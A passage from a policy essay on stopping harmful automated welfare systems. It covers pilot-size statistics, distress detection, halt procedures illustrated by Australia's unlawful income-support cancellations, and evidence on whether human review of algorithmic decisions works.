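In 2026, the chair of the Work and Pensions Committee opened an inquiry and said that more than 240 people had been the subject of such reviews since 2020, calling this "just the tip of the iceberg". That is plausible, given how many people have to notice and report a case before a review begins, but nobody knows how many cases were never reviewed. DWP could find out more by matching death registrations to its files and examining a random sample of deaths that occurred within six months of an adverse decision, whether or not anyone had blamed the department.

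Families often know things that are missing from the file, yet DWP's *Minutes of the Serious Case Panel 10 Feb* record that the department was still considering whether to share review findings with them. According to DWP, the panel collects themes from complaints, reviews and coroners' reports, and its terms of reference do not allow it to examine individual cases.

In several of the cases from 2023–24, the distress had already reached the department:

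- A Universal Credit claimant wrote to DWP and threatened self-harm. Staff did not start the Six-Point Plan, DWP's procedure for such statements, and someone made a sanction decision without considering the claimant's mental health.
- Another claimant sent a message saying they were suicidal. Staff did not take the right action or identify the person as vulnerable.
- Staff did not consider the Six-Point Plan for a disability claimant who had expressed suicidal thoughts, or explore why the person was withdrawing their claim. The claimant was detained in a psychiatric hospital and could not tell DWP.

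The first two people had told DWP in writing, so better detection would not have helped them. An agency should therefore also measure how long it takes for a trained person to speak to the sender after such a message arrives.

### What a pilot of 500 people cannot rule out

A small pilot can't quantify rare harms, though agencies often rely on pilots to find serious harm before launch. In 2022 the NSW Government said that all AI systems should go through a pilot, and that teams should be able to quantify unintended consequences even at that stage.

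Suppose an agency tries a system on 500 people and none suffers serious harm. If the true risk for each person is p, the chance of seeing no harm in 500 independent cases is (1 − p)^500. The highest risk still compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/500 = 0.6%

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. If the agency then applied the system to 500,000 people, a risk of 0.6 per cent would mean serious harm to 3,000 of them. That is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero, but the agency cannot claim that the pilot showed the system to be safe.

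| People in the pilot, none harmed | Highest plausible risk | Possible number harmed among 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 50 |

The calculation assumes that the agency would have noticed every serious harm. If it detects only half, the limit for a pilot of 500 people that found no serious harm doubles to about 1.2 per cent, or 6,000 people. The calculation also assumes that the participants resemble everyone else, but volunteers who are comfortable online will make almost any system look safer than it is.

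A pilot of the English reassessments could have missed a serious risk of suicide. If reassessment really caused 6 additional suicides per 10,000 people, a pilot of 500 people would have had roughly a 75 per cent chance of including none. The same risk would cause about 600 additional suicides among a million people.

Larger pilots expose more people to harm, so it makes sense to look for more common warning signs too. At the study's central estimate for mental health problems, 500 reassessments would have produced about 135 additional cases. A survey comparing those 500 people with a similar group outside the pilot could probably have detected an effect that large, but might have missed one at the low end of the study's range. An agency can also compare missed rent, food-bank referrals and emergency admissions between the two groups. It should then expand in stages and keep counting harms,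 because even a pilot of 30,000 would not rule out 50 serious harms.

### Should software look for distress?

Software could search every incoming message for signs of danger faster than any team of people. DWP already uses a machine-learning model to identify child maintenance arrangements that may break down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* (2026) reports DWP's own estimate that the project keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears. The department can later check predictions of missed payments against its records, but it will rarely learn whether someone flagged as distressed really was.

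As with fraud flags, most alarms would be false. Suppose 100,000 messages arrive in a week and 100 come from people in danger. A tool that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest will raise 2,088 alarms, of which about 4 per cent are correct. But a false alarm leads only to a ten-minute call, and the agency would spend just under four hours of staff time for each person in danger it reached. That seems well worth it, provided the first response is a call from someone trained and not a visit from a police officer.

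How much the software intrudes on privacy depends on what it reads. A person who writes to a benefits agency about wanting to die presumably expects somebody there to read it, but would not expect the agency to search their medical records, bank transactions or social media for signs of depression. Such a search would be justified only if it made detection much more accurate.

Fear of disclosure may be the most serious of the three problems, because it could make detection worse. A mother who thinks that admitting to suicidal thoughts will start a child-protection inquiry, or count against her disability claim, has a good reason to say nothing. DWP acknowledges that some people choose not to share information with it. The agency should tell people what it looks for and who will see the result, use the flag only to offer help, and keep it from fraud investigators and out of eligibility decisions.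 It should also say that it cannot promise complete secrecy, because staff may have to call an ambulance or protect a child.

Software that reads messages will also miss everyone who has stopped writing. A much simpler rule would reach some of them. Before closing a claim for lack of contact, the system would check the file for a request for adjustments or a mark for extra support, and pass the case to a person if it found either. That rule would have caught at least 1,080 of the 1,640 closed Employment and Support Allowance claims.

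## When should the activity stop, and who stops it?

An officer who hears that a caller has no money for food can record it in seconds, but a deduction due later that week will still go ahead unless somebody stops it. The agency has to decide in advance what each halt covers and who can order it, because an officer who needs three signatures won't get them before the deduction is made.

### Three levels of halt

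| | One person | Everyone exposed to the same fault | The whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | The person is in significant distress, or the evidence against them looks wrong | Lawyers doubt one type of decision, or several serious reports share a cause | The agency cannot tell which outputs are wrong |
| What stops | Letters, deductions, debt collection, any pending cancellation | That type of letter, calculation or cancellation | Every automated adverse decision |
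| What continues | Payment, urgent help, a case review | Payment at the last correct rate, urgent help, manual decisions | Payment from the last reliable record, urgent help, new claims decided by hand |
| Who can order it | Any frontline officer | The responsible officer on duty | A named senior official or their deputy |

How much to halt depends on what caused the problem. If a man with depression owes a genuine debt but cannot cope with the repayments, stopping his deductions is enough. If he owes nothing because the program counted his wages twice when his employer appeared under two names, the agency should also stop deductions for everyone else whose employer appears that way. Similarly, the tribunal rulings on Robodebt should have led the government to halt every debt based on averaged income. An agency that cannot yet tell who is affected should begin with the wider halt and narrow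 it as it learns more.

A halt also has to change what happens to the person, which may take more than stopping the software. Blocking the cancellation is enough for someone who is about to lose a payment. But stopping new cancellations does not help a woman whose payment stopped last week. She needs the agency to start paying her again, with arrears.

### Switching off a system that pays people

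Turning everything off is the simplest way to stop an automated system, but it may be the worst way to stop one that pays benefits. If the software that calculates 100,000 fortnightly payments of A$800 is turned off on Tuesday, recipients won't get the A$80 million due on Thursday. They will be as short of money for rent and food as anyone whose payment the software wrongly cancelled.

An agency can avoid this by building separate switches, so that it can stop refusals, recoveries and penalties while payments continue. If the calculation itself is in doubt, the agency can repeat each person's last reliable payment and give new applicants a provisional flat rate. However, if 4 per cent of the 100,000 people had a change in circumstances that should have cut their payment by an average of A$100, the agency would overpay A$400,000 a fortnight. It should promise in advance not to recover that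 money, because otherwise the halt will create new debts. That promise may need a change in the law, so the agency should settle it before launch.

The NSW Government's 2022 framework required project teams to rate the risk that an AI system is "a single point of failure" for a service. A team that rates this risk as high has no safe way to switch the system off. South Africa's distress grant may be in that position. If the government's barrister was right that a new checking method would stop payments, the lack of a fallback was itself a serious fault, though a court could not create one within a month.

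### Australia's income-support cancellations

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) halted an unlawful automated process, but late, quietly and only in part. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes what went wrong.

Unemployed people in Australia must agree to a job plan, apply for jobs and attend appointments to receive income support. Since July 2018, DEWR has enforced these "mutual obligations" through the Targeted Compliance Framework, which runs mostly on automated software. Contracted employment companies record many of the failures. A person who misses a requirement without a valid reason receives a demerit. After five demerits, and two checks of whether they can meet their requirements, they enter a "penalty zone". There they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for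 the second. A third failure cancels their payment, and they have to wait four weeks and apply again.

Until 8 April 2022, the law required officials to impose these penalties on anyone who persistently failed to comply without a reasonable excuse. On that date "must" became "may", so officials at Services Australia also had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate. It might not be if, for example, someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

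The software did not include the second question. As soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, the software cancelled the payment. Between April 2022 and July 2024, officials and the software unlawfully cancelled payments 985 times in this way, affecting 964 people.

DEWR believed that the amendment only brought the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment. In April 2021, while DEWR was drafting the bill, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and called a meeting on the bill "critically important". The two agencies met within days, but the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia pursued the question afterwards. Both agencies' quality checks were based on the assumption that automatic cancellation was lawful,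 so the checks could not detect the fault.

An outside adviser eventually noticed it. DEWR then took almost ten months to stop.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Lawyers advising DEWR on a separate issue warned that the cancellations might be unlawful |
| About six weeks later | DEWR formally asked for advice |
| March 2024 | DEWR received draft advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR's Secretary, its most senior official, paused cancellations for persistent failures but did not announce it |
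| September 2024 | The lawyers finalised their advice; DEWR paused a second type of cancellation, for people who had not reconnected with employment services within four weeks |
| November 2024 | DEWR briefed the Ombudsman and mentioned the halt alongside its quarterly statistics |
| February 2025 | The Secretary announced the pause at a Senate hearing |
| March 2025 | DEWR paused payment reductions and a further type of cancellation |
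| June 2025 | DEWR began contacting the 964 people |

The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk, but thought the draft advice of March 2024 was enough reason to stop. A halt in September would have been easy to justify, because there were only about 36 cancellations a month (985 in 27 months), and one official could have decided them by hand. If cancellations continued at that rate, about 350 people lost their payments while DEWR consulted its lawyers.

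Even after DEWR had decided to pause cancellations, a further 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically under a different section of the Act. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes a letter dated 7 February 2025 that warned a job seeker that the next failure might lead to cancellation, although DEWR had paused cancellations seven months earlier. DEWR did not revise its guidelines for the employment companies until June.

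DEWR stopped cancelling payments, its rarest and harshest penalty, but throughout that time it continued to suspend them, which affected far more people. A suspension withholds money until the person reconnects with employment services. According to ACOSS (2025), the national council of welfare organisations, suspensions affect nearly 240,000 people every three months. People usually get the money back, but someone without savings may miss a rent payment in the meantime.

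The unlawful cancellations disproportionately affected already disadvantaged people. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people made up 46 per cent of those affected, compared with 16 per cent of people using the employment service. DEWR or Services Australia had recorded a sign of vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness, for 24 per cent of those affected.

### Compensation and restart

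By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people. The two agencies had paid 604 of them a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445. DEWR compensated only people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the new discretion lawfully. This limit has some justification, because some officials would have considered the person's circumstances and cancelled the payment anyway. But DEWR was trying to reconstruct, up to three years later, a judgement that nobody had made, and people who disagreed with the result had to find old evidence themselves. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called the approach neither fair nor reasonable. Paying the other 313 people the average amount would have cost about A$450,000.

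The second type of cancellation affected many more people. A joint statement by five organisations, published in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), put the number at more than 80,000 in a single year before the pause. One of the five, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. DEWR has not accepted that figure, but in October 2026 it began inviting people who are likely to be eligible for compensation to claim it. According to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks*, eligible cancellations could date from any time between December 2020 and the end of 2025. The end date is more than a year after the pause, so any cancellations made despite the pause can also be covered.

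In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, published in August 2026, DEWR's current Secretary, Simon Duggan, wrote that each paused power would return only once he was satisfied that the decision-making and the software would operate lawfully. On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed the second type of cancellation and suspensions for people who refuse suitable work. It had rewritten its notices to explain what people must do, by when and how to seek a review. Cancellations for persistent failures, which began the affair, remain paused until early 2027 while DEWR adds human decisions to the process.

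Restarting in stages was sensible because it lets DEWR monitor one power before restoring the next. But DEWR was less careful about the order, and resumed cancellations with only a draft of the Digital Protections Framework. Parliament had required the Secretary in 2022 to make this framework, a set of binding rules on matters such as fairness and accessibility in online employment services. The five organisations also warned that people routinely waited more than three hours when they rang the helpline about unfair penalties. Being told to ring for a review is of little use to someone who can't get through before the deadline.

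Duggan also had to approve the restart of a system that his own department runs. The Ombudsman's recommendation left the decision to the Secretary, asking only that he be "satisfied" that DEWR had fixed the errors. Deloitte had examined the software in 2025 and could not vouch for its decisions. DEWR could have answered its critics better if an outside reviewer had certified the repaired version before the restart and published the results.

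### A procedure for stopping and restarting

The procedure below is a proposal. Most of its steps respond to something that DEWR did late or left out.

1. Set the threshold. The agency lists the events that oblige it to halt. Draft legal advice that a type of decision is probably unlawful should be on the list, because lawyers can take months to finish a final version.
2. Name the officer. One official, with a deputy for nights and holidays, can stop the activity without asking permission. That official's performance targets should not include savings from the system. An executive who wants to reverse the halt has to say so in writing and give reasons.
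3. Limit the time. The agency sets a deadline for the stop to reach everyone who acts on the system's output, including the printers who post its letters and any debt collectors. A first halt might then last ten working days, by which time the officer must confirm, narrow or end it. If nobody decides, the halt continues. At DEWR, the cancellations continued while nobody decided.
4. Tell people. Staff and contractors hear the same day. Affected people hear within a few days, in plain words, what has stopped, what they still have to do and whom to call. The agency withdraws any letter that is no longer true. Someone who doesn't know that the agency has halted her debt will go on worrying about it.
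5. Decide by hand. Officials take over the most urgent cases first, starting with people who have no income. At half an hour each, 80,000 cancellations a year would occupy about 22 full-time staff, which a national agency could manage if it had trained them beforehand.
6. Preserve the records. Before anyone repairs the software, the agency saves the faulty version, its data and every letter it produced. DEWR's repairs to two earlier faults in the same system caused a third, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. Without the old versions, investigators could not easily tell which fault had affected whom.
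7. Correct past decisions. The agency searches back to the first day of the fault, restores what people lost and asks them about further losses in the same letter. It doesn't wait for them to claim.
8. Get independent approval to restart. Someone outside the programme, and preferably outside the agency, tests the repaired system on the cases that went wrong and on new ones. The agency then restarts with a small batch.

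The first halt should require much less evidence than the restart, because a mistaken ten-day halt delays some letters and deductions, while a mistaken restart harms people again just after they have learned that the agency was wrong about them.

### How many serious reports are too many?

Legal advice can give a clear reason to stop, but reports of distress arrive one at a time, and some will come in however well the system works. Suppose an agency sends 10,000 debt letters a week. From past experience, it expects two reports a week of significant distress or immediate danger, but one week it receives seven.

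If reports arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the number in each batch follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is λ, the probability of exactly k reports is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. The agency adds up the probabilities of 0 to 6 reports and subtracts the total from 1:

P(7 or more) = 1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2 + 1.333 + 0.667 + 0.267 + 0.089) ≈ 0.0045

A batch this bad would occur by chance about once in 220 batches, which is a good reason to stop sending the letters and read the seven reports. The probability that the letters are harmless is a different figure, because it also depends on what else the agency knows, such as whether it has just changed the wording.

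An agency that checks every week has 52 chances a year of a false alarm. The table shows how often different thresholds would produce false alarms, and how quickly each would detect a real tripling of the rate to six reports per 10,000 letters.

| Halt at | Chance of a false halt in one batch | Chance of at least one false halt in a year | Chance of halting on a given batch if the rate has tripled |
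|---|---|---|---|
| 5 reports | 5.3% | 94% | 71% |
| 6 reports | 1.7% | 58% | 55% |
| 7 reports | 0.5% | 21% | 39% |
| 8 reports | 0.1% | 6% | 26% |

With a threshold of seven, the agency would send an average of 2.5 batches at the tripled rate before the rule stopped it, and about ten more people than usual would suffer serious distress. With a threshold of five, it would send an average of 1.4 batches, and about six more people than usual would suffer serious distress. However, the lower threshold would cause between two and three false halts a year, instead of one every four years. If a halt only delays debt letters for a few days, five is the better threshold. Seven may be better for a system where a halt leaves people waiting for a decision.

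The agency can stop the activity as soon as the fifth or seventh report arrives, without waiting for the end of the batch. This causes no extra false alarms, because the count can only rise. Checking every possible seven-day period would cause more false alarms. People may report distress weeks after a letter, so the agency should count each report against the batch that prompted it.

The calculation can overstate or understate the harm. A television programme about debt letters might prompt several people to report old harm at once, so their reports would not be independent. If only a quarter of seriously distressed people tell the agency, two reports mean that eight people are seriously distressed. Whatever the total, each of the two "expected" people still needs the activity halted in their own case.

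### When one death is enough

A death calls for different reasoning, because it would be indefensible to wait for enough deaths to show statistically that the letters cause harm. If 12 in every 100,000 adults die by suicide each year, which is roughly the Australian rate, the expected number of suicides among 10,000 people in the four weeks after they receive a letter is 0.09. A death unconnected with the letter would therefore follow about one batch in eleven, so a single death is very weak statistical evidence that the letter caused it.

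A halt is justified because whatever harmed one person may also harm others. If a man died after receiving a demand for money he did not owe, the agency can find out within days whether the same calculation produced other demands. Delaying those letters for a week would do little harm, while another death would be irreversible. The agency should stop sending that type of letter and have someone outside the programme read the file and speak to the family, if they are willing. If the reviewer finds no shared cause, the agency can resume sending the letters.

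The same calculation gives about nine suicides in four weeks for a programme that writes to a million people, and halting after each one would mean that the programme never ran. A very large agency therefore needs a narrower rule. It could halt only when something links the death to its own action, such as a disputed debt, a recent cancellation or a call in which the person mentioned the letter.

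### Lessons from medical research, and their limits

Medical researchers have long had to decide when to stop a trial that may be hurting people. In many large drug trials, a data monitoring committee of outside experts compares the groups' results at set points, while the doctors and patients do not know who is receiving the drug. The committee can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is doing harm, if it is clearly working, or if the trial can no longer produce a useful result.

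Checking a clinical trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a committee tests at the 5 per cent level at each of five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent. One common remedy is to require much stronger evidence at the early checks, such as a result that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 trials. Committees will often stop a trial on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, and benefits agencies could sensibly do the same. They could also follow trial practice by writing the stopping rule before anyone has seen the results.

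Researchers who interview people about bereavement or abuse often follow a distress protocol. If the participant becomes upset, the interviewer pauses and offers a break, a different question or an end to the interview. If the participant mentions self-harm, the interviewer brings in a clinician, and someone phones afterwards to check on them. A benefits officer can follow most of these steps, but if a cancelled payment is causing the distress, ending the call will not remove the immediate cause in the way that ending an interview usually does.

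The comparison with research studies fails mainly because claimants are not volunteers and may lose their income if they withdraw, whereas study participants can leave without penalty. Patients can also usually return to ordinary treatment when a trial stops early, but an agency that halts an automated system has to build the alternative itself.

Officials may also have a legal duty to act. Before 2022, Australian law required them to penalise persistent failures, and they could not suspend the rule indefinitely just because it caused distress. They could delay a decision, change how the agency carried it out and report the harm to ministers. A halt can last as long as a decision is unlawful or unsound, but a halt to a correct decision has to be temporary, because only Parliament can change the law that causes the harm.

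### What the law requires

Rules on suspending a system differ in what they count as a reason. Section 6.7 of the Australian federal guidance says that agencies should be prepared to "quickly and safely disengage an AI system" when someone identifies an issue that they cannot resolve. The Digital Transformation Agency gives three examples, all of them security failures (a data breach, unauthorised access and system compromise), and tells agencies to consider them in their continuity and security plans. The wording doesn't exclude distress, but it gives little support to an official who wants to stop a debt programme that is secure but cruel. Waiting until an issue proves unresolvable is also too late, since an agency could keep the system running for months while it tried to resolve the problem.

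Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend its use if there is reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Serious distress could qualify as a risk to health, and a wrongful loss of benefits could affect fundamental rights. This duty will apply once the Act's high-risk rules take effect. The article does not specify what happens to people's payments during the suspension, so an agency could comply and still leave people without money.

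In the US, memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to stop using high-impact AI that does not meet its minimum risk-management practices. The duty to stop therefore depends mainly on whether the agency has done its testing, monitoring and training. A system could meet every requirement and still distress people, though proper monitoring ought to reveal that distress. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice, for example if following it would seriously impede critical operations.

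New York's 2024 LOADinG Act, which covers automated decisions by state agencies, contained the most direct stopping rule. If an impact assessment found discriminatory or biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system and any information the system had produced. The legislature narrowed the Act in 2025, so the rule is safer to treat as a model than as a current duty. The ban on using the information is worth copying, because a fraud score can stay on a person's file long after the agency has switched off the software that produced it. However, the rule applied only when an assessment found discrimination or bias, so it would not have stopped a system that harmed every group equally.

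None of these rules clearly covers the Australian cancellations. The software applied a fixed rule, and the EU's Act, for example, does not treat programs that only follow human-written rules as AI. Agencies need a stopping rule for any automated decision system, whatever technology it uses.

### Backlogs, fraud and false claims of distress

A halt creates a backlog, so managers will object to it, and a careless restart can then do more harm than the halt. If an agency sends 10,000 letters a week and stops for two weeks, 20,000 will be waiting. Sending them all in one week, along with the usual 10,000, would triple that week's calls. At 12,000 letters a week, the agency would clear the backlog in ten weeks and might be able to handle the calls. It should check the waiting letters first, because some will contain the fault that caused the halt.

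Fraud losses are a stronger objection, since some people will receive money they should not get. In the earlier example of a fraud tool, paying every flagged person A$800 for one more fortnight would give A$144,000 to the 180 who had committed fraud, some of which the agency could recover later. Stopping every payment would withhold A$784,000 from the 980 who had not. But when there is specific evidence of theft, such as someone having just redirected several claimants' payments to one new bank account, an official should block those transfers the same day and pay the real claimants by another route. Halting the recovery of a genuine debt costs even less, because the person still owes the money.

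Some people will claim to be in distress to escape a deduction, and more may do so once they learn that it works, though it is hard to predict how many. For debts, the incentive is small, because a four-week halt only delays A$100 of repayments for a person who repays A$50 a fortnight. The incentive is larger when a halt keeps a full payment going. The agency can limit it by reviewing cases quickly and having a trained officer decide on any extension.

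Requiring medical proof before the first halt would deter some false claims, but it would also exclude people who are too ill to see a doctor or cannot afford one. If an officer wrongly believes a caller who says she is thinking about suicide, the agency loses a few weeks' deductions, but if the officer wrongly disbelieves her, she may die. The officer should therefore stop the action first and leave any doubts to the reviewer.

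## When does human oversight work?

Governments often respond to worries about automation by promising that a person will check the result. This check protects people only if the reviewer can spot the software's mistakes, has the power to correct them and doesn't add too many new ones. For example, a reviewer who takes over a halted case cannot help the claimant if the software's answer is final, or if she has only two minutes for the file.

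### Approvals, exceptions and monitoring

| Kind of oversight | What the person examines | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each case | Every decision, before it takes effect | A mistake that the evidence in one file reveals | Faults that look normal because every file has them |
| Review of exceptions | Cases that a rule, a score or a complaint picks out | Unusual circumstances and conflicting records | Wrong decisions that nothing picked out |
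| Monitoring of the whole system | Random samples, appeals, complaints and totals | Faults that affect many people | The person whose rent is due tomorrow |

An agency that can end someone's only income needs all three. It also has to choose carefully which cases it sends to a reviewer as exceptions. If the rule that selects them uses the same faulty data as the decision, the reviewer may never see the worst cases.

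### Power, knowledge, self-control and intentions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer can reduce risk only if she meets four conditions, whichever job she has.

A human overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. "Pseudo-options" that only seem to give her influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work, don't count. A benefits officer has a pseudo-option if she can tick "disagree" on her screen but the decision letter goes out anyway.

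Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which an overseer can lose through exhaustion or work so dull that nobody could concentrate on it. Her intentions must also fit the role, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Targets that reward clearing cases can conflict with this, because they give an official a reason to approve cases.

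On this account, anyone with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. An effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. This supports the rule proposed earlier for when an agency may blame an officer for an error.

The conditions come from philosophical argument, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough for a particular job. *Don't blame me* (2026) provides some experimental support. Participants oversaw a task that ended in a drone crash, and those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. These are reports of feelings, so they can't show that powerless overseers miss more errors, though an officer who cannot change anything has little reason to study the file.

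*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, links overseers' self-control and good intentions to stimulating work, autonomy and a sense that the job matters. A benefits agency might therefore have officers alternate between reviewing files and talking to claimants.

Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report each time they override a system may accept wrong outputs to avoid the paperwork. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) report a similar effect from an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. An agency can reduce this incentive to accept outputs by also asking for written reasons for a random sample of acceptances.

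### When checking adds errors

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. A reviewer's hit rate is the share of wrong decisions that she corrects, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct decisions that she wrongly changes. If her hit rate is 70 per cent and her false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, she makes things worse:

| | Before review | Decisions she changes | Wrong after review |
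|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Correct decisions | 950 | 95 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 130 | 110 |

She judges 89 per cent of the files correctly, which sounds respectable, but the software alone got 95 per cent right.

If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share that is wrong after review is p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f. Review reduces the number of errors only if ph is greater than (1 − p)f. In the next table, the reviewer's hit rate stays at 70 per cent and the software's error rate varies.

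| Wrong per 1,000 before review | Wrong after review, with 10% false alarms | False-alarm rate below which review helps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 110 | 3.7% |
| 125 | 125 | 10% |
| 200 | 140 | 17.5% |

The more accurate the software is, the more cautious a reviewer has to be about changing its output. Good triggers help by sending her files that are more likely to be wrong. In the earlier example of case-review triggers, 12 per cent of the selected decisions were wrong, compared with 3 per cent of all adverse decisions. Even so, this reviewer would increase the number of errors in the selected decisions from 180 to 186.

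A second opinion can help more. If a colleague with the same hit and false-alarm rates must independently agree before any change takes effect, the pair will correct 49 per cent of the wrong decisions and wrongly change 1 per cent of the correct ones. Errors fall from 50 to 35, and the colleague has to read only 130 files. Real colleagues tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would probably be smaller.

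Counting errors also treats every mistake as equally harmful. Suppose all 1,000 decisions are refusals of support, and the reviewer grants support to 35 people who were entitled to it and 95 who were not. Total errors rise, but wrongful refusals fall from 50 to 15. Her review is worthwhile if refusing an entitled person does at least about 2.7 times (95 divided by 35) as much harm as paying someone who isn't entitled. That seems likely when people need the money for food.

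Both of her rates can change. If her queue doubles and her hit rate drops to 40 per cent, 125 decisions will be wrong after review even if she raises no extra false alarms. Rare errors are also harder to find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in simulated images of baggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. People who expect few targets also tend to raise fewer false alarms, so the table may exaggerate the damage when errors are rare.

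Automation bias lowers the hit rate further. Sterz and colleagues note that giving less attention to a reliable system can be rational, although a long run without trouble can turn this into "learned carelessness". One remedy is to have the officer record her own answer before she sees the software's, because a risk score draws attention to the facts that fit it. This takes longer, so an agency with long queues might do it only for a random tenth of cases.

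### Evidence from policies, experiments and child protection

Governments adopted human oversight without much evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) compared the assumptions in 41 policy documents with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight gives agencies "a false sense of security" about flawed systems. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it must justify doing so and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

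Experiments support much of this pessimism. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. An overseer therefore needs some advantage over the software, such as information it lacks.

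When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports a child at risk, a child-protection screener uses a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide whether a social worker should investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the ones they should have seen. Screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They were especially good at noticing scores that were too low.

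The screeners had heard the caller's account and could read the family's history, so they didn't have to rely on the score. Their choices appear to have been sound. For example, when the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families that screeners referred for investigation.

Overall, the share of investigated reports that led to a new case rose from 18 per cent before the tool to 21 per cent after it, and the share linked to an existing case rose from 19 to 23 per cent. Other changes in the county could have contributed to this improvement. The figures also exclude children whose reports the screeners turned away, some of whom may have needed help.

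Michigan's experience was worse. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. The agency could demand up to four times the disputed sum as a penalty on top of repayment. It later re-examined its findings:

| | Fraud findings re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No human involvement | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

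Fraud findings were wrong far less often when staff were involved, but almost half of the findings involving staff were still wrong. These figures are not enough to determine how much the staff helped, because the cases with and without staff involvement may have differed from the start.

If they were alike, 85 of every 100 accusations reaching staff would have been false. To get the reversal rate down to 44 per cent, staff would have had to reject at least 73 of those 85, or 86 per cent, a higher share than the reviewer in the earlier example caught. About 10,000 false findings would still have remained, because even good reviewers miss many false accusations when most of those they receive are false.

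### Revenue NSW: a signature without knowledge

Revenue NSW collects unpaid fines partly through garnishee orders, which require a bank to hand over money from a debtor's account. The law gave the decision to an official, but from 2016 software selected the debtors and issued the orders. According to the NSW Ombudsman's 2021 report *The New Machinery of Government*, the agency issued 6,905 orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19.

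In March 2019, after the Ombudsman's inquiries, Revenue NSW added a staff member to authorise the orders before the system sent them. One official approving all 1.6 million orders a year would have about four seconds for each. She would formally have causal power, since she could decline to sign, but she could not know which accounts held only last week's benefit payment. Revenue NSW also set a minimum balance that its orders had to leave in the account. That rule probably protects more people than the approval step, because it works however many orders the software produces.

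### Aged care: knowledge without power

Australia's aged-care assessors meet the people they assess but cannot change the result. After an assessor enters the answers from an interview, one algorithm in the Integrated Assessment Tool sets a funding level and another sets a priority for home care. Funding ranges from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An error of one level changes a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

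Assessors could override the tool until the government removed that power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, a Senate hearing was told (The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*). Experts had advised against the change. Officials at the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) said in emails that "assessment delegates" decide the funding level but must follow the methods in the rules. A delegate therefore signs a decision the algorithm has already made. The government has since let delegates send an assessment back if they find errors in it, but this doesn't help when every answer is correct and the result still makes no sense.

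The department argues that funding is limited and a standard method shares it consistently. This argument deserves weight because two assessors may judge the same person differently, and unrestricted overrides can add errors. But it depends on the algorithm being more accurate than the assessors, and no public study has compared the algorithm's results with the care that people turned out to need.

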